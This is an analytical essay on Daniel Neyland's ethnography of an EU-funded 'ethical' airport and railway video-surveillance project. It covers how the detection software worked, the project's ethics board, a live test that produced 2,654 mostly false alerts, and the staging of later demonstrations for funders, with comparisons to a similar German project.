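# Daniel Neyland on demonstrating an "ethical" surveillance algorithm to ethics experts, operators and funders

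## What was the system, and who had to be convinced that it was ethical?

Daniel Neyland is a sociologist who studies technology ethnographically, by spending long periods among the people who make and use it. In the early 2010s he spent three years inside a European project that was building a video surveillance system for an airport and a train station. He studied the project's work and was also responsible for its ethics. The project's members called the system ethical because it would show security staff only the few images that mattered and delete nearly everything else. *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (Neyland, 2019) follows the project from its first e-mail to its search for buyers. The fifth chapter covers the demonstrations staged for outsiders who were to judge the technology. These were due while the software still had trouble telling people from bags.

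Neyland wrote the book at Goldsmiths, University of London. He is now Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol, whose page *Professor Daniel Neyland* lists cement, parking and speeding drivers among his past subjects. He was invited to join the project because of his earlier work on surveillance. The project's coordinator wanted him to oversee the ethics of the technology and provide an assessment that was at least partly independent.

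Neyland's counter-proposal was to sit in the project's meetings for three years, raise ethical questions as the design took shape, and report to a panel of outsiders. Ethical assessors commonly judge a technology by its consequences or by fixed principles, and Neyland thought that both methods needed a finished object, which this project did not have. Its algorithms would keep changing, and by the time their consequences were clear, the important design decisions would already have been made. The other members accepted his proposal, though they asked how one person could work inside the project and assess it from outside. The project paid for his work. According to a note in his article on the outside panel, *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System* (Neyland 2016), the team did not shape his results.

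### The project and its three aims

Neyland doesn't name the organisations in his book. "SkyPort" owns and operates two large European city airports, "StateTrack" is a state railway, and the computer scientists come from "University 1" in the UK and "University 2" in Poland. The other organisations are a technology firm and a Spanish consultancy. But the acknowledgements include the European Union grant number, 261653, which CORDIS, the EU's public database of research results, lists as ADDPRIV, short for "Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance". CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* names the sites as Milan's Linate airport and the Villaverde Alto commuter station in Madrid, and the operators as SEA and Renfe. Neyland also co-wrote one of the project's official reports, which assessed the system's likely impact on the organisations that would use it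 (McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland, 2014). ADDPRIV ran from 1 February 2011 to 31 March 2014, according to Zazzeri's entry in the EU-funded project directory Cyberwatching.

The EU gave the project €2.8 million on the strength of a bid with three ethical aims:

- The system would show operators less video, by selecting only the "relevant" images.
- It would store less, by automatically deleting irrelevant footage, perhaps 95% of the total.
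- It would do both without any new surveillance algorithms or new camera networks.

The coordinator had written these aims to answer familiar complaints about video surveillance, chiefly that people are watched too much and recordings are kept too long. The first two aims follow from the observation that almost nothing cameras record in airports and stations is useful for security (under 1%, according to CORDIS). For the third, the computer scientists would re-purpose software they already had. In early meetings they spoke of "dropping in" their algorithms, as if these were finished and only the system around them remained to be built.

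All three aims depend on the software correctly recognising what is relevant. If it misses a real event, the system may delete the footage before operators see it. If it raises a false alert, operators watch and store video of people who have done nothing, which the project had promised to reduce. Technical performance was therefore part of the ethical claim from the beginning.

### How the software finds an abandoned bag

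The airport and the railway worked with the computer scientists to choose three kinds of event for the software to detect: a person entering a forbidden area, a person moving in the wrong direction, and abandoned luggage. Abandoned luggage is the hardest to detect because the software has to follow two objects and the relation between them.

Video from the existing cameras first passes through a component that evens out differences in quality and frame rate between old and new cameras. The software then separates things that might matter from the building around them, using a standard technique called background subtraction. The computer scientists made a detailed digital map of the empty airport and the empty station, and the software treats anything on camera that is not on the map as a candidate for further attention. The map greatly reduces the computing needed later, but it goes out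 of date whenever the building changes, as happened when a shopfront was altered and when the airport rearranged its security entrance.

The software then classifies each candidate object. It traces the object's edges using 200 points and compares the outline with stored models of people, luggage, cleaners' trolleys, signposts and so on. The project called the results "human-shaped objects" and "luggage-shaped objects", which is accurate because the software detects groups of pixels with roughly the right outline and dimensions. It does not identify individuals. The team had considered recognising people by face, iris or gait, but rejected all three because they required too much processing and worked reliably only if people stood still in a controlled space for a few seconds.

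The software then tracks each object by drawing a rectangle, called a "bounding box", around it and recording its size, position, direction and speed. The rectangle is enough for detecting wrong-way movement and entry into forbidden areas. It was too crude to tell a bag from the person holding it, so the computer scientists added a closer, pixel-by-pixel outline for luggage, which required more computing.

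The algorithm that Neyland prints in his first chapter, a short IF-THEN rule, comes into play only at this point. The system issues an "abandoned luggage" alert if the software has classed an object in the chosen area as luggage, the object is separate from a human-shaped object, the distance between the two exceeds a set threshold, and this has lasted longer than a set time. Neyland mentions 2 or 10 metres as possible distances, and 30 seconds or a minute as possible times.

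An invented example shows how those numbers affect the alerts. Suppose a traveller puts down a suitcase at 9:00:00, walks at one metre per second to a kiosk 15 metres away, buys a newspaper, and starts back at 9:00:45. With thresholds of 10 metres and 60 seconds, there is no alert, because she is more than 10 metres away for only 40 seconds, from 9:00:10 to 9:00:50. With thresholds of 2 metres and 30 seconds, she crosses the 2-metre line at 9:00:02 and the system sends an alert at 9:00:32, while she is still at the kiosk. If she had left to board a plane instead, the looser thresholds would have triggered an alert at 9:01:10. Stricter thresholds detect abandoned luggage sooner but also produce more false alerts.

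No choice of threshold can correct a mistake in the earlier steps. For example, the software repeatedly classified glare on the airport's shiny floor as abandoned luggage. Once a patch of glare has that label, it meets the rule's remaining conditions if it stays still and nobody is beside it. The computer scientists joked about rebuilding the airport to suit the system, with higher ceilings, even lighting and narrow passages to channel the crowd.

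### What the operator sees

A conventional control room has a bank of monitors that show everything all the time. The new design replaces them with a list of text alerts, so the operator has no general view. Clicking on an alert opens the few seconds of video that set it off. If the clip shows something worth pursuing, the operator tags it as relevant and the system keeps it. Otherwise, the operator tags it as irrelevant and the system deletes it. The project settled on deleting irrelevant footage, and the data derived from it, every 24 hours, following advice that Neyland based on Italian data protection principles.

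When the operators and their managers saw this interface, they complained at once that a picture of a lone bag with a red box around it was of little use. They needed to know who had left the bag, where that person had come from and where the person had gone. The computer scientists responded by adding "route reconstruction", which relies on a database of the routes people commonly take through the building and the time they need to walk from one camera to the next. Starting from the image in the alert, the software estimates where the person probably was earlier or later, searches the footage from cameras there for a box of similar dimensions, and offers the operator possible matches. The operator accepts or rejects each one until the route is complete.

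This made the system more useful, but it also made it harder to explain how the system was ethical. The software now had to record the size, speed and movements of everyone who passed so that it could later find the one person of interest. The project was generating a new kind of data about passengers to show and keep less video of them.

### The ethics board

Neyland reported to an ethics board, which was his means of being both inside and outside the project. He put it together himself, from people who were unlikely to approve a surveillance system without scrutiny. By his account, it consisted of a Member of the European Parliament who was working on the new EU data protection law, two national data protection authorities, two privacy academics, and two members of civil liberties groups. CORDIS names the participants, including officials of the Irish and Spanish authorities and the parliamentarian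 Jan Philipp Albrecht, but only one person on its list, from the campaign No CCTV, clearly belongs to a civil liberties group.

The board met three times, first about ten months into the project. Neyland described how the system worked at that stage, and the members saw the technology. Their questions were passed to the team and included in public reports. At the first meeting, the data protection officials asked whether the system needed more prior data than existing ones, whether it profiled people, and how long a person's features would remain identifiable after an operator tagged that person as a suspect. In response, the computer scientists made sure that nobody could load a particular person's data, such as body dimensions, into the system in advance, and that the measurements of human-shaped objects were deleted along with the video. These changes are the best evidence in Neyland's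 account that the board did more than lend its name to the project.

One civil liberties representative warned that as surveillance becomes less visible, it becomes harder to find legitimate ways to resist it. Changing the deletion schedule would not address this concern. The deletion system also frequently left some files behind in tests, so the board could ask whether the second aim had been met at all.

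The third aim, "no new algorithms", caused the longest-running difficulty. The team had expected to use ready-made algorithms, but these were "learning" algorithms, which had to run through tens of hours of video from each site while the computer scientists reviewed their mistakes. After the trouble with the glare, the team also had to develop the code further. According to the 2016 article, the question of how far an algorithm could change before it counted as new was never resolved. The official papers don't make the aim any clearer. The project's stated objective on CORDIS was that algorithms for finding and retrieving images of suspicious people "will be developed". The final summary traces the event-detection software to an earlier EU project, INDECT, but describes the algorithms for linking footage across cameras as "novel algorithms". Neyland reports that the British team also brought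 its route reconstruction from a previous project, so "no new algorithms" may be defensible if it means that nobody started from scratch, but in that sense it put almost no limit on what the project could build.

Neyland's own role was also a concern. He had thought of his reports as partial and modest, but the board expected an expert's verdict, including on whether the system was meeting its ethical aims. The members knew the system largely through his presentations, so his descriptions could ease their worries or add to them. One of the data protection officials asked, "How can he ensure he remains impartial?"

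Neyland did not claim that he could. Instead, he brought the computer scientists and future users before the board, along with the technology as it then stood and the system's logs of its own deletions. He called this "distributed witnessing", meaning that the judgement did not have to rest on any one person's account. It was a sensible remedy, and it gave the board ways to check what he told them. He was still not independent, since he had chosen the board's members and remained the main channel between them and the team. The same caution applies to readers of the book, who know what happened in the project's meetings mostly from him.

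CORDIS describes the board's work rather differently. It reports that after the first two meetings the project completed an "ethics scoreboard" of ten legal and six ethical principles, and presented preliminary results against them at the last meeting. The scoreboard is close to the assessment by fixed principles that Neyland had argued against at the outset, although CORDIS describes the list as a starting point that needs continual updating.

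The project had to persuade other outsiders besides the board. Its original proposal committed it to demonstrations for three audiences. Neyland would run the demonstrations for the first audience, a group of ethics experts, policy makers and academics who were to hold the project to its ethical proposals. The second audience, the "end users", were airport and railway staff, who would judge the system's strengths and weaknesses for their own work. The third was the funders, and the project planned to show them the system live in the airport at the end of the project.

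## What did each audience see, and what happened in the live test?

The ethics experts saw the system first. Neyland invited a group of them to a demonstration and ran sponsored sessions at three conferences to reach more academics. At these events he showed footage in which members of the project acted out suspicious behaviour. None of the events took place at the airport or the station, so he could not show the software working on a live feed. He also could not use recordings of ordinary passengers, because they had not agreed to appear.

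The audience watched an earlier recording of the software picking out events such as an abandoned bag, issuing alerts and reconstructing the route of the person responsible. Even the alerts were recorded, as the software was not analysing anything in the room.

Neyland told his audiences that the footage was recorded and that the people in it were acting. He then asked them what ethical advantages and disadvantages they saw. He wanted them to be able to question the technology without a presenter steering what they noticed. He also assured them that the recordings gave a more or less realistic picture of what the system could do. He believed this at the time, but later called his approach somewhat naive.

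Using actors made sense, because filming passengers without their consent would have conflicted with the aims of a privacy project. But it meant the people Neyland had asked to question the system did not see it deal with a crowd of strangers.

### Six hours on the airport's cameras

The second audience was the airport's security operators, who monitored the surveillance screens. Several members of the project met in an office at the airport to show them a more developed version of the system, with a revised interface. This was to be the first demonstration using the airport's live camera feed. The team did little to prepare. The audience was whichever operators were available, together with their manager, and nobody had worked out a story to tell them about how the technology would improve.

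The computer scientists had prepared a numerical comparison to show that the new system detected suspicious events at least as well as the existing one, while showing and storing less video. For abandoned luggage, they needed to know how many items the operators normally found. The operators usually scanned the monitors for anything that looked out of place and radioed security staff on the terminal floor to inspect it. The operators estimated that they did this about once an hour, or six times in six hours.

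Neyland and Möllers describe the set-up in *Algorithmic IF…THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power* (2016), which compares this project with a similar one in Germany. The computer scientists ran the software on the live feed for six hours while the operators carried on with their normal work, so that passengers' safety did not depend on the experiment. The scientists planned to count correct alerts, false positives (alerts for something that was not there) and false negatives (real events that the software missed). Neyland wanted the same figures for the ethics experts, because he did not think anyone could judge the system's ethics without knowing whether it worked.

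The software flagged 2,654 items.

That is about 442 alerts an hour, or one every eight seconds. If six of all the alerts were real, about 0.2% were correct. An operator who needed ten seconds to open, view and tag each clip would have taken more than seven hours to get through six hours of alerts, even without doing anything else. The operators arrived just as the team finished gathering the results, before anyone had time to investigate what had gone wrong. The team had to hand the figures to their manager anyway.

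The total of 2,654 alerts is solid, but the error rate was not measured. Six was the operators' estimate of how many abandoned items they would normally find in six hours, and neither account gives the number they actually found during the test. The computer scientists had too many alerts to check, so they subtracted six from the total, as a working assumption, to get 2,648 false positives. That figure is right only if the software found all six real items. Nobody reports a count of false negatives, so it may have missed some or all of them. Neyland also uses "items" and "alerts" interchangeably, so it is unclear whether the total includes repeated alerts for the same object. The result is poor despite these uncertainties, because even if the operators had underestimated the amount of abandoned luggage tenfold, nearly 98% of the alerts would still have been false.

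### What the software had mistaken for luggage

The computer scientists later checked a random sample of the alerts. According to Neyland, the things that the software had reported as abandoned luggage included reflective surfaces, sections of wall, a couple embracing and a person studying a departure board. He doesn't give the size of the sample or say how common each kind of error was.

These mistakes came from different stages of the process. The software should have used its digital map of the empty airport to rule out the walls from the start. The couple and the person at the departure board were not on the map, so the software was right to examine them, but it should then have recognised that their outlines were not those of bags. To illustrate a problem the team never solved, Neyland prints a picture of a wall that the software labelled as luggage.

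Other pictures in the chapter show how one mistake could lead to another. In one, the software has classified a person and a bag as a single piece of luggage. In another, it has separated a bag from its owner, which is the first step towards a false alert. A third shows a box around a person's head. The body did not stand out from the background, so the software classified the head as a whole person. A whole person who looked that small would have to be far from the camera, so the software calculated that the person was standing in a forbidden area.

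When the team discussed the results, the computer scientists turned out to know a good deal already about when the software worked and when it did not. It did best with video at 15 frames per second, which gave it enough detail without overloading it. It also did better with cameras mounted fairly high, steady lighting and floors that were not shiny. It did worse with crowds, sunshine and large amounts of luggage. Neyland and Möllers explain some of the reasons. In a crowd, people's legs block a low camera's view. Changing light moves the shadows, which alters an object's apparent edges and makes the object harder to classify and to follow from one camera to the next. A bag that stands out clearly against one kind of floor may hardly show against another.

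An airport has all these difficulties at once, and the station had most of them too. The project's official final summary on CORDIS gives little sign of this. According to the summary, the partners first tested the integrated system on video recorded at the airport, then on video from nine cameras in Linate's arrivals area, where they identified and solved "several issues". The summary also states that the system separated relevant from irrelevant video "in a precise and reliable manner", but it includes no alert counts or error rates to support this. The software may have improved after the live test, but by Neyland's account it was still giving disappointing results a month before the final demonstration.

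The live test also changed what Neyland thought of his own demonstrations. He had thought he was replaying the system at work, but he now learned that the recordings contained only footage the software could handle, with the difficult cameras, floors and crowds left out. Recorded video can be as informative as a live test if someone picks an ordinary hour of footage and runs the software on it for the first time, but not if the footage was chosen because the software does well on it. Neyland had told the ethics experts about the recording and the acting, but he could not tell them about the selection because he had not understood it himself. They had therefore been discussing the ethics of a system that seemed to make few mistakes. He had intended to pass the results of the live test on to them, though he does not say whether he did.

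### "Do you want to tell the truth?"

The third audience, the research funders, was the most pressing problem because the live test took place only weeks before the project was due to demonstrate its technology to them. The team called a meeting to decide what to do. One of the computer scientists pointed out that the project had promised the funders in its original description a demonstration of the train station as well as the airport. The team would therefore also have to map a second complicated building, which had the same low cameras, changing light, several kinds of floor and plenty of people.

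Neyland reconstructs the discussion from his fieldnotes. A computer scientist began by saying, "it doesn't work well enough. We should use recorded data." Nobody replied. The same person then asked the project coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" Again nobody replied, though the silence was a little shorter. Neyland suggests that the discussion was awkward because the members disagreed about who was to blame for the airport results, and because some may have felt that recorded data would undermine the final demonstration.

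The coordinator then said that the airport demonstration had to be live. For the station, the team would record "an idealised version of the system" and tell the funders' reviewers that there was not enough time to switch the configuration from one site to the other. He added that this would be consistent with the project description, and that the team would say two installations had required "a huge integration". When several people looked as if they wanted to respond, he told them he saw no need for anyone to say anything else.

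The explanation about time may have been partly true, since adapting the system to a new building was a lot of work. But a few moments earlier, the computer scientist had said the reason was that the system did not work well enough. This is the closest thing in Neyland's account to a plan to mislead an audience.

The idealised demonstration involved selecting material twice. First, the team would choose footage from the best-placed cameras, with one type of floor, one lighting condition and few people about. Then they would run the software on it and record the responses, repeating this until they had a set that matched what they expected, and removing any errors. Project members thought a demonstration kept more of its integrity if only the footage was recorded and the software had to analyse it afresh, because the software could still fail, which was impossible once its responses were recorded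 too. The team eventually used both kinds of recording.

The meeting became much more efficient once there were tasks to hand out. The railway's staff were to start recording video and send details of their camera layout, and the computer scientists were to work out which cameras to use.

### Finding a place where the bag would work

A live demonstration was risky. In the German project that Möllers studied, researchers invited police officers, security companies, industry representatives and their funders to watch their software detect the theft of a painting. A professor lifted the painting off its easel and everyone turned to the screen, where nothing happened. One of the researchers joked that he had forgotten to mention that this was also a chance to see work in progress. Neyland and Möllers report that the team later suggested the cause might be something as small as a missing hyphen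 in a message between two parts of the system.

At the airport, the coordinator wanted to demonstrate detecting abandoned luggage, which he called the "king" of event detection. The team held two more meetings there. When they let the software run on its own and pick out whatever happened, the results were still disappointing, so they began to change the conditions.

The team first looked for a quiet time of day, because someone walking between the camera and the bag could confuse the software. They settled on late morning or early afternoon, between the main waves of flights. Even by the operators' count, real abandoned luggage turned up only about once an hour. The funders could not be expected to wait that long, so an airport employee in plain clothes would have to abandon a bag.

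Supplying the bag also let the team choose which one to use. The software did not recognise colours as such, but one computer scientist reasoned that a bright object would contrast with the airport's walls and floors and so be easier to separate from the background. Another suggested wrapping the luggage in an orange high-visibility vest, but the coordinator ruled this out for the final review because it would look suspicious. The team considered a yellow recycling bin, which was about the right size and might pass for luggage from a distance. They then wrapped a team member's bag in yellow printed paper and compared it with an unwrapped one. The wrapping made little difference, and the software did poorly with both.

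The location did make a difference. In one small, precisely defined part of the airport, the software seemed to get every step right, from background subtraction to the alert. The team favoured the back of the terminal, away from natural light, where the floor had non-reflective grey tiles. They also needed a spot where no pillar blocked the camera's view of the bag and the employee could walk away along a route with the same lighting and flooring.

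In the live test, nobody had counted how often the software missed real luggage. In this later search, the team put down bags itself and could find only one spot where the software reliably reported them. Neyland gives no miss rate, and "disappointing" could cover several kinds of failure, but the search strongly suggests that the system missed real bags as well as reporting ones that weren't there. Lowering its sensitivity to reduce the false alerts would probably have made it miss more.

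The employee had to leave the bag in exactly the right position. In the first trials, the employee and the computer scientists talked by phone while adjusting it, which the funders would notice. The coordinator proposed using a marker pen to mark the points where detection worked perfectly. The airport's cleaners would have removed the marks before the demonstration, a month away, so a computer scientist suggested putting tape on the floor, out of the camera's view. The reviewers would not see it because they would be watching from another room. Neyland does not say whether anyone put the tape down. After two days of rehearsal, the employee could leave the right bag in the right place without instructions and make it look natural, and the software issued its alert.

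### What the funders learned

The team had been preparing to present a rehearsed event as if it were an ordinary one. Neyland was still responsible for reporting on the project's ethics, and at the final preparation meeting he objected that what the team planned to show and hide fit poorly with accountability and transparency, which were common themes in contemporary ethics. Most of the team supported making the demonstration more open, since this was a research project. They agreed to tell the funders that the person with the bag worked for the airport and that the abandonment was staged, and to give the employee instructions in front of the funders.

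The coordinator had earlier rejected an orange vest because it might arouse suspicion, but after this late intervention the team agreed to explain the staging openly. They agreed to disclose mainly the acting, however. Neyland does not mention any agreement to tell the funders that the bag had to go in one particular spot because detection was unreliable elsewhere, or that the software had raised 2,654 alerts in six hours a few weeks before. He had also told the ethics experts about the actors, but that had not been enough for them to understand how well the system worked.

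Neyland's chapter stops at the decision and does not describe the demonstration, but Neyland and Möllers describe some of it. The funders knew that a bag was unlikely to be abandoned during their visit and that parts of the event were staged. The software detected the bag, and the detection was live, since the software had to process the camera feed as it came in and could have failed. But one correct alert is very little evidence that the system worked well, because its main known fault was raising far too many alerts, and software that flagged almost everything in view would have passed the same test.

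The team did not have to repeat the result anywhere else in the airport. They could instead describe what the system might do in a suitable building, and much of that discussion was criticism of existing terminals and their old cameras. Neither the chapter nor the article records the funders' verdict, or whether anyone told them how the team had selected the train station footage.

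## In what sense were these demonstrations performances of ethics?

The project's demonstrations can fairly be called performances of ethics, but the phrase is not Neyland's. He writes about the "integrity" of a demonstration, which can be material (whether the thing on show is what it appears to be), visual (who and what is seeing, and whether they see correctly) and moral (whether the project and its members deserve trust).

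The word "performance" also covers two ideas. One is staging, with a script, rehearsals and an audience. The airport employee who spent two days practising how to abandon a bag was performing in this sense. The other is performativity, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that some statements bring about what they describe. A chair who says "I declare this meeting open" opens the meeting by saying so. Sociologists later applied the idea to economics. Donald MacKenzie, for example, argued that traders who rely on a model can push market prices towards the ones it predicts, and that using a model can also make it less accurate.

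Neyland discusses performativity mainly in his last chapter, on the search for investors, but he also writes that the demonstrations brought a moral and material "world into being". This seems partly right. If funders and ethics experts accept that a system is ethical, the project may gain money, a reputation and a chance to install it somewhere. But their acceptance cannot make the software distinguish a suitcase from glare. The team came closest to making its claim true by choosing the hour, the floor and the bag to suit the system, and that would have worked for only a few minutes in one corner of the terminal. The demonstrations were therefore performances of ethics mostly in the sense that they were staged. The team showed a few successful detections so that the audience would conclude that a less intrusive kind of surveillance was on its way.

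### What earlier studies of demonstrations add

Neyland borrows from science and technology studies, a field that examines how scientists and engineers work in practice. Catelijne Coopmans, who studied demonstrations of digital mammography software, wrote in 2010 about how presenters manage "revelation and concealment", or what they show and hide. Harry Collins made a similar argument about a train crash in 1988.

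Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved nuclear waste by rail in strong flasks, and the public was unhappy about this. On 17 July 1984 the board ran a 239-ton train into one of the flasks at 100 miles per hour on a disused line, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. Millions watched on television. Collins and Pinch report in *Crash!* (2002) that the board's chairman, Walter Marshall, afterwards said of anyone who still had doubts that "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

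Collins called this a "display of virtuosity" rather than an experiment. Viewers did not see the failed rehearsals and judgement calls behind the crash, which are what specialists normally attack when they dispute a result. The display also encouraged viewers to believe that flasks like this one would survive any accident, when they had seen only one flask survive one crash. The board did have more evidence than viewers saw, because the crash belonged to a series of tests that included dropping and crushing. In the airport project, by contrast, the unseen evidence was much worse than what the audience was shown.

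Demonstrations can also make a future seem present. Neyland takes this idea from Nik Brown's work on expectations about technology and from Lucy Suchman, who with colleagues described prototypes as a way to align developers and users. Wally Smith noted in 2009 that even a system's faults can help, because a presenter who admits them looks honest and can describe them as problems for the next version. Talk of how well the surveillance software might work in a more suitable building had the same effect.

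Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that a demonstration persuades people only if they judge it similar enough to real use, which requires them to set aside the differences and accept the presenter's criteria. Someone who agrees that a bag on grey tiles in a quiet hour is much the same as a bag in a crowd has already accepted most of the presenter's claim. But Smith warned in 2004 against treating audiences as dupes. Potential customers often know a technology's limits, and may suspend disbelief because they hope to gain something.

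Very little of this applied to the unprepared demonstration for the airport's operators. It was the least staged of the three and the only one whose audience is known to have received results from an ordinary six hours in the terminal.

### Integrity and the comparison with fake art

Neyland uses fakes to explain what makes a demonstration convincing, beginning with a 1992 study by Colin Clark and Pinch of the mock auction, a con in which sellers persuade a crowd to overpay for poor goods. The sellers build up a routine and hint at a reason for the apparent bargains, for instance that the goods are stolen and must be sold quickly. The buyers act as they would at any sale. They rely on what the sociologist Harold Garfinkel called a relation of undoubted correspondence, meaning they take a thing to be what it appears to be.

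A forged painting relies on the same trust. It needs a history, such as records of earlier sales and an entry in an auction catalogue, as well as dust of a plausible age and brushstrokes that experts recognise as a particular artist's. The painting points to this history, and the history points back to the painting. In Neyland's terms, the painting is the index and the history is the context. Somebody has to put the two together and then hide that work, so that they seem always to have belonged together. The experts who vouch for the painting also take a risk, because people may suspect them of having a financial interest if it turns out to be fake.

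In the surveillance project, the index was an alert with a few seconds of video, and the context was the airport or station on an ordinary day. The audience was supposed to take the alert as an example of what the system would pick out from whatever was happening there. An alert is not that kind of example when the team has chosen both the bag and the place. Neyland adds that a successful demonstration leaves its witnesses feeling no need to go to the airport and check. The live test amounted to such a check, and the correspondence between index and context did not hold.

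The comparison with art is limited because a forgery is fake under any conditions, whereas this software was real and did sometimes detect a bag. Its audiences also knew that they were looking at a research project rather than a finished product. They needed to know how often it would succeed with other floors, cameras and crowds, which error rates can express. The concept of integrity can show where a demonstration might mislead, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how badly.

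### What the software could "see"

Studies of demonstrations usually examine what the presenter allows the audience to see. Neyland counts the algorithm as a viewer too. The audience has to see the software classify the bag correctly, and a presenter can manage either the classification or what the audience sees of it.

This helps explain what went wrong with the sessions for ethics experts. Neyland had thought recorded footage was an acceptable substitute for a live feed as long as only the people in the room knew about the recording, because the software would treat the images like any others. But the recordings left out the conditions the software handled badly, so they concealed what Neyland calls "the partially seeing algorithm", one that works well in some places and badly in others.

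A statistician could make the same point without referring to seeing, by saying that the recordings came only from conditions with a low error rate. Neyland's version has the advantage of including the people, who knew different amounts about where the software failed. Neyland himself vouched for the recordings in good faith, without knowing how selectively they had been made.

### Why accuracy was an ethical matter

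Neyland saw no clear division between whether the system worked and whether it was ethical, and the design supports his view. The aims of seeing less and storing less both depend on the detector, since every false alert opens a clip that the project had promised not to show. The system also keeps that clip, and any footage that route reconstruction adds, until an operator has reviewed it. If alerts arrive faster than operators can tag them, as they did in the live test, unreviewed clips accumulate.

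The project had promised to show operators only what was relevant, and a smaller volume of irrelevant video does not meet that promise. Even a bad detector reduces the amount of video on display, because a conventional control room shows everything. If ten cameras ran for six hours and each of the 2,654 alerts opened a ten-second clip, operators would have about seven hours of clips to view, compared with 60 hours of video across the old monitors. But nobody watches all 60 hours. Operators scan the monitors for anything out of place, whereas an alert directs them to look closely at particular people, nearly all of whom have done nothing.

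If security staff found that the system had missed an event and deleted the only record of it, they would have a good argument for storing everything longer, which is the practice the project was trying to end.

Accuracy was still only part of the ethical question. Good error rates could have shown that the system worked as promised, but not that the promises were the right ones. Even a perfect detector would still measure and track everyone who walked past, and the ethics board's worry about surveillance becoming harder to notice and resist would apply to it at least as strongly.

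The promise to delete needed evidence of its own. The computer scientists initially favoured the usual method of deletion, which removes the route to a file and leaves the data in place. The coordinator and the ethics board wanted something more thorough, so the team designed a module with three parts:

- A scheduler listed the files to delete, with the start and end of each stretch of video.
- An "erase agent" overwrote the data and checked the result against the scheduler's list.
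- A log generator recorded the file names, the time taken and the method of overwriting.

An administrator could then compare the log with the amount of video that normally passed through the system in 24 hours.

In tests at the airport, the module failed to collect all the video frames and the data derived from them. It left "orphan frames" behind, and the log kept showing partial failure. Neyland remarks that the machine had become an expert in demonstrating its own failures. Most of the problems occurred at the overwriting stage. The team could delete complete files by the less secure method, or corrupt them by hand, but it could not make secure deletion work automatically.

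Neyland treats the log as a puzzle about proving that something no longer exists, since the proof is itself a new thing that raises new questions. The log was also arguably the most honest display in the project, because nobody had rehearsed it or picked out its best results, and it recorded what was happening inside the system whether or not this suited the team. However, checking the deleted files against the scheduler's list cannot reveal a frame that was never on the list. The comparison with daily totals was meant to catch such gaps.

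### Was it deception?

Neyland argues that the demonstrations were not "simply and only" a matter of deception. This is defensible, but it covers very different conduct. If deceiving people means trying to make them believe something you think is false, then Neyland did not deceive the ethics experts, because he believed what he told them. The coordinator, however, planned to say that the train station demonstration was recorded because time was short. That looks like an attempt to deceive, even if time really was short, because a colleague had just given a different reason.

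Both demonstrations come out as low in integrity, and the concept does little to distinguish them. Neyland starts from a dictionary definition that gives "integrity" two meanings, having strong moral principles and being whole. A demonstration may have one kind of integrity without the other, since an honest presenter can still show an audience a misleading selection. The analysis is valuable for explaining how well-meaning people came to misrepresent a system. It does not excuse anyone, and who was at fault still depends on what each person knew and intended.

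Neyland reports which kinds of recording the project's members thought had more integrity, and he often uses their distinctions. He cites critics who say that research on performativity accepts market participants' terms too readily. A similar complaint could be made about relying on the project team's standards, since the team is likely to have a generous idea of what counts as a fair demonstration.

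The closest comparison is Möllers's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *Forschen im Kontext von Videoüberwachung*. She spent two years with a group of 25 to 30 people whom the German government paid to develop cameras that would detect dangerous situations automatically. The journal *Social Studies of Science* later published her chapter on the group's demonstrations as *Shifting in and out of context*.

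The group's first public demonstration failed, partly because nobody had switched on some of the sensors. In the final one, the researchers showed the software detecting a person in a forbidden zone. One of them marked the zone on a map on a large touch screen, and another asked the audience for a volunteer. A colleague stepped forward and walked straight across a 600-square-metre hall to a spot they had agreed on beforehand, where the colleague was supposed to trigger the alert. Another researcher sat half hidden behind a column at a computer that could restart the system within seconds, hoping no one would notice. The airport team, by contrast, had decided to tell its funders that the person with the bag was an employee.

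Another episode in Möllers's account comes closer to a performance of ethics in the everyday sense. The group had promised to add acoustic sensors, but the doctoral researcher responsible had no time for them and could not fit them into his dissertation. He and a colleague asked one of the project's legal scholars whether they could drop the sensors on legal grounds. She found that they could argue this, and gave the funder's representatives a long presentation on why privacy law ruled out using the sensors in practice. Her legal conclusion may well have been correct, but it was not why the group had dropped the sensors. As another researcher told Möllers, saying "we're not doing it because we can't is not an option". Möllers notes in a later article that the funding programme required projects to include social scientists or legal scholars. Here, the legal scholar's expertise was supposed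 to keep the project within the law, but the group also used it as a respectable excuse for breaking its promise.

Möllers concludes that these performances did more to establish the researchers as entrepreneurial scientists than to show that their system was useful. Like Neyland, she objects to calling this "mere deceit". The researchers faced pressure from a government that wanted a marketable product, universities that expected publishable research and a public worried about surveillance, and some had their own doubts about surveillance. This explains well why they staged what they did, but the funder still received a false account of why the sensors were gone.

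It is harder to tell whether the funders were fooled. The German funding body could have ended the project after the failed demonstration but let it continue, and was satisfied overall even though the project produced no marketable system. It then rejected an application for a follow-up project and declined to say why. This behaviour would fit a funder that believed the show, but also one that expected prototypes to fail and was really assessing the team. Möllers says she can't be certain how well the group convinced its funder.

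The ethics experts were in a weaker position. They had no obvious reason to play along, and they did not know how selective the footage was. Someone who knows that demonstrations make the product look good still cannot tell from this alone whether a tenth of the alerts are false or nearly all of them.

Each study describes a single project and was written by a researcher who spent years inside it. Möllers states that her case study cannot support general conclusions, and she offers it as a challenge to sweeping theories about how science is changing. Neyland had a stake in his project, and readers have only his word that his objection led the team to be more open with the funders. But he is frank about his own naivety, and much of what he reports is unflattering to the project. The German case makes his account more credible, although the two are not entirely independent, since he and Möllers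 have written about them together. The studies show in detail how publicly funded research teams can end up staging their results, but not how common this is.

### The people on camera

Passengers were not in the audience for any of the demonstrations. Data protection officials and civil liberties members represented their interests on the ethics board, and project members played them in the recordings. Neyland had kept real passengers out of those recordings because they had not consented, but the live test used images of whoever was in the airport, and he does not mention anyone asking for their consent. The team could have replied that the cameras were already running and that it was not showing the footage to outsiders. But passengers had the most to lose from false alerts, and they never had a chance to ask about them.

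*How Tech Trials Put Society to the Test* (2025) discusses street tests of automated vehicles and police pilots of facial recognition. It argues that such trials use society as a testing ground while undermining the conditions for judging technology from the standpoint of social life. This description is too harsh for the airport project, because Neyland set up the ethics board so that outsiders could question the system, and the board led to real changes in the design. However, the board could speak only for passengers in general, not for the particular people the software had mistaken for luggage.

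## What does the case imply for judging claims about AI systems?

Most people who hear about a surveillance system never attend a demonstration of it and rely on what its makers write. In its later documents, this project's members sounded much more confident than they had been at the airport.

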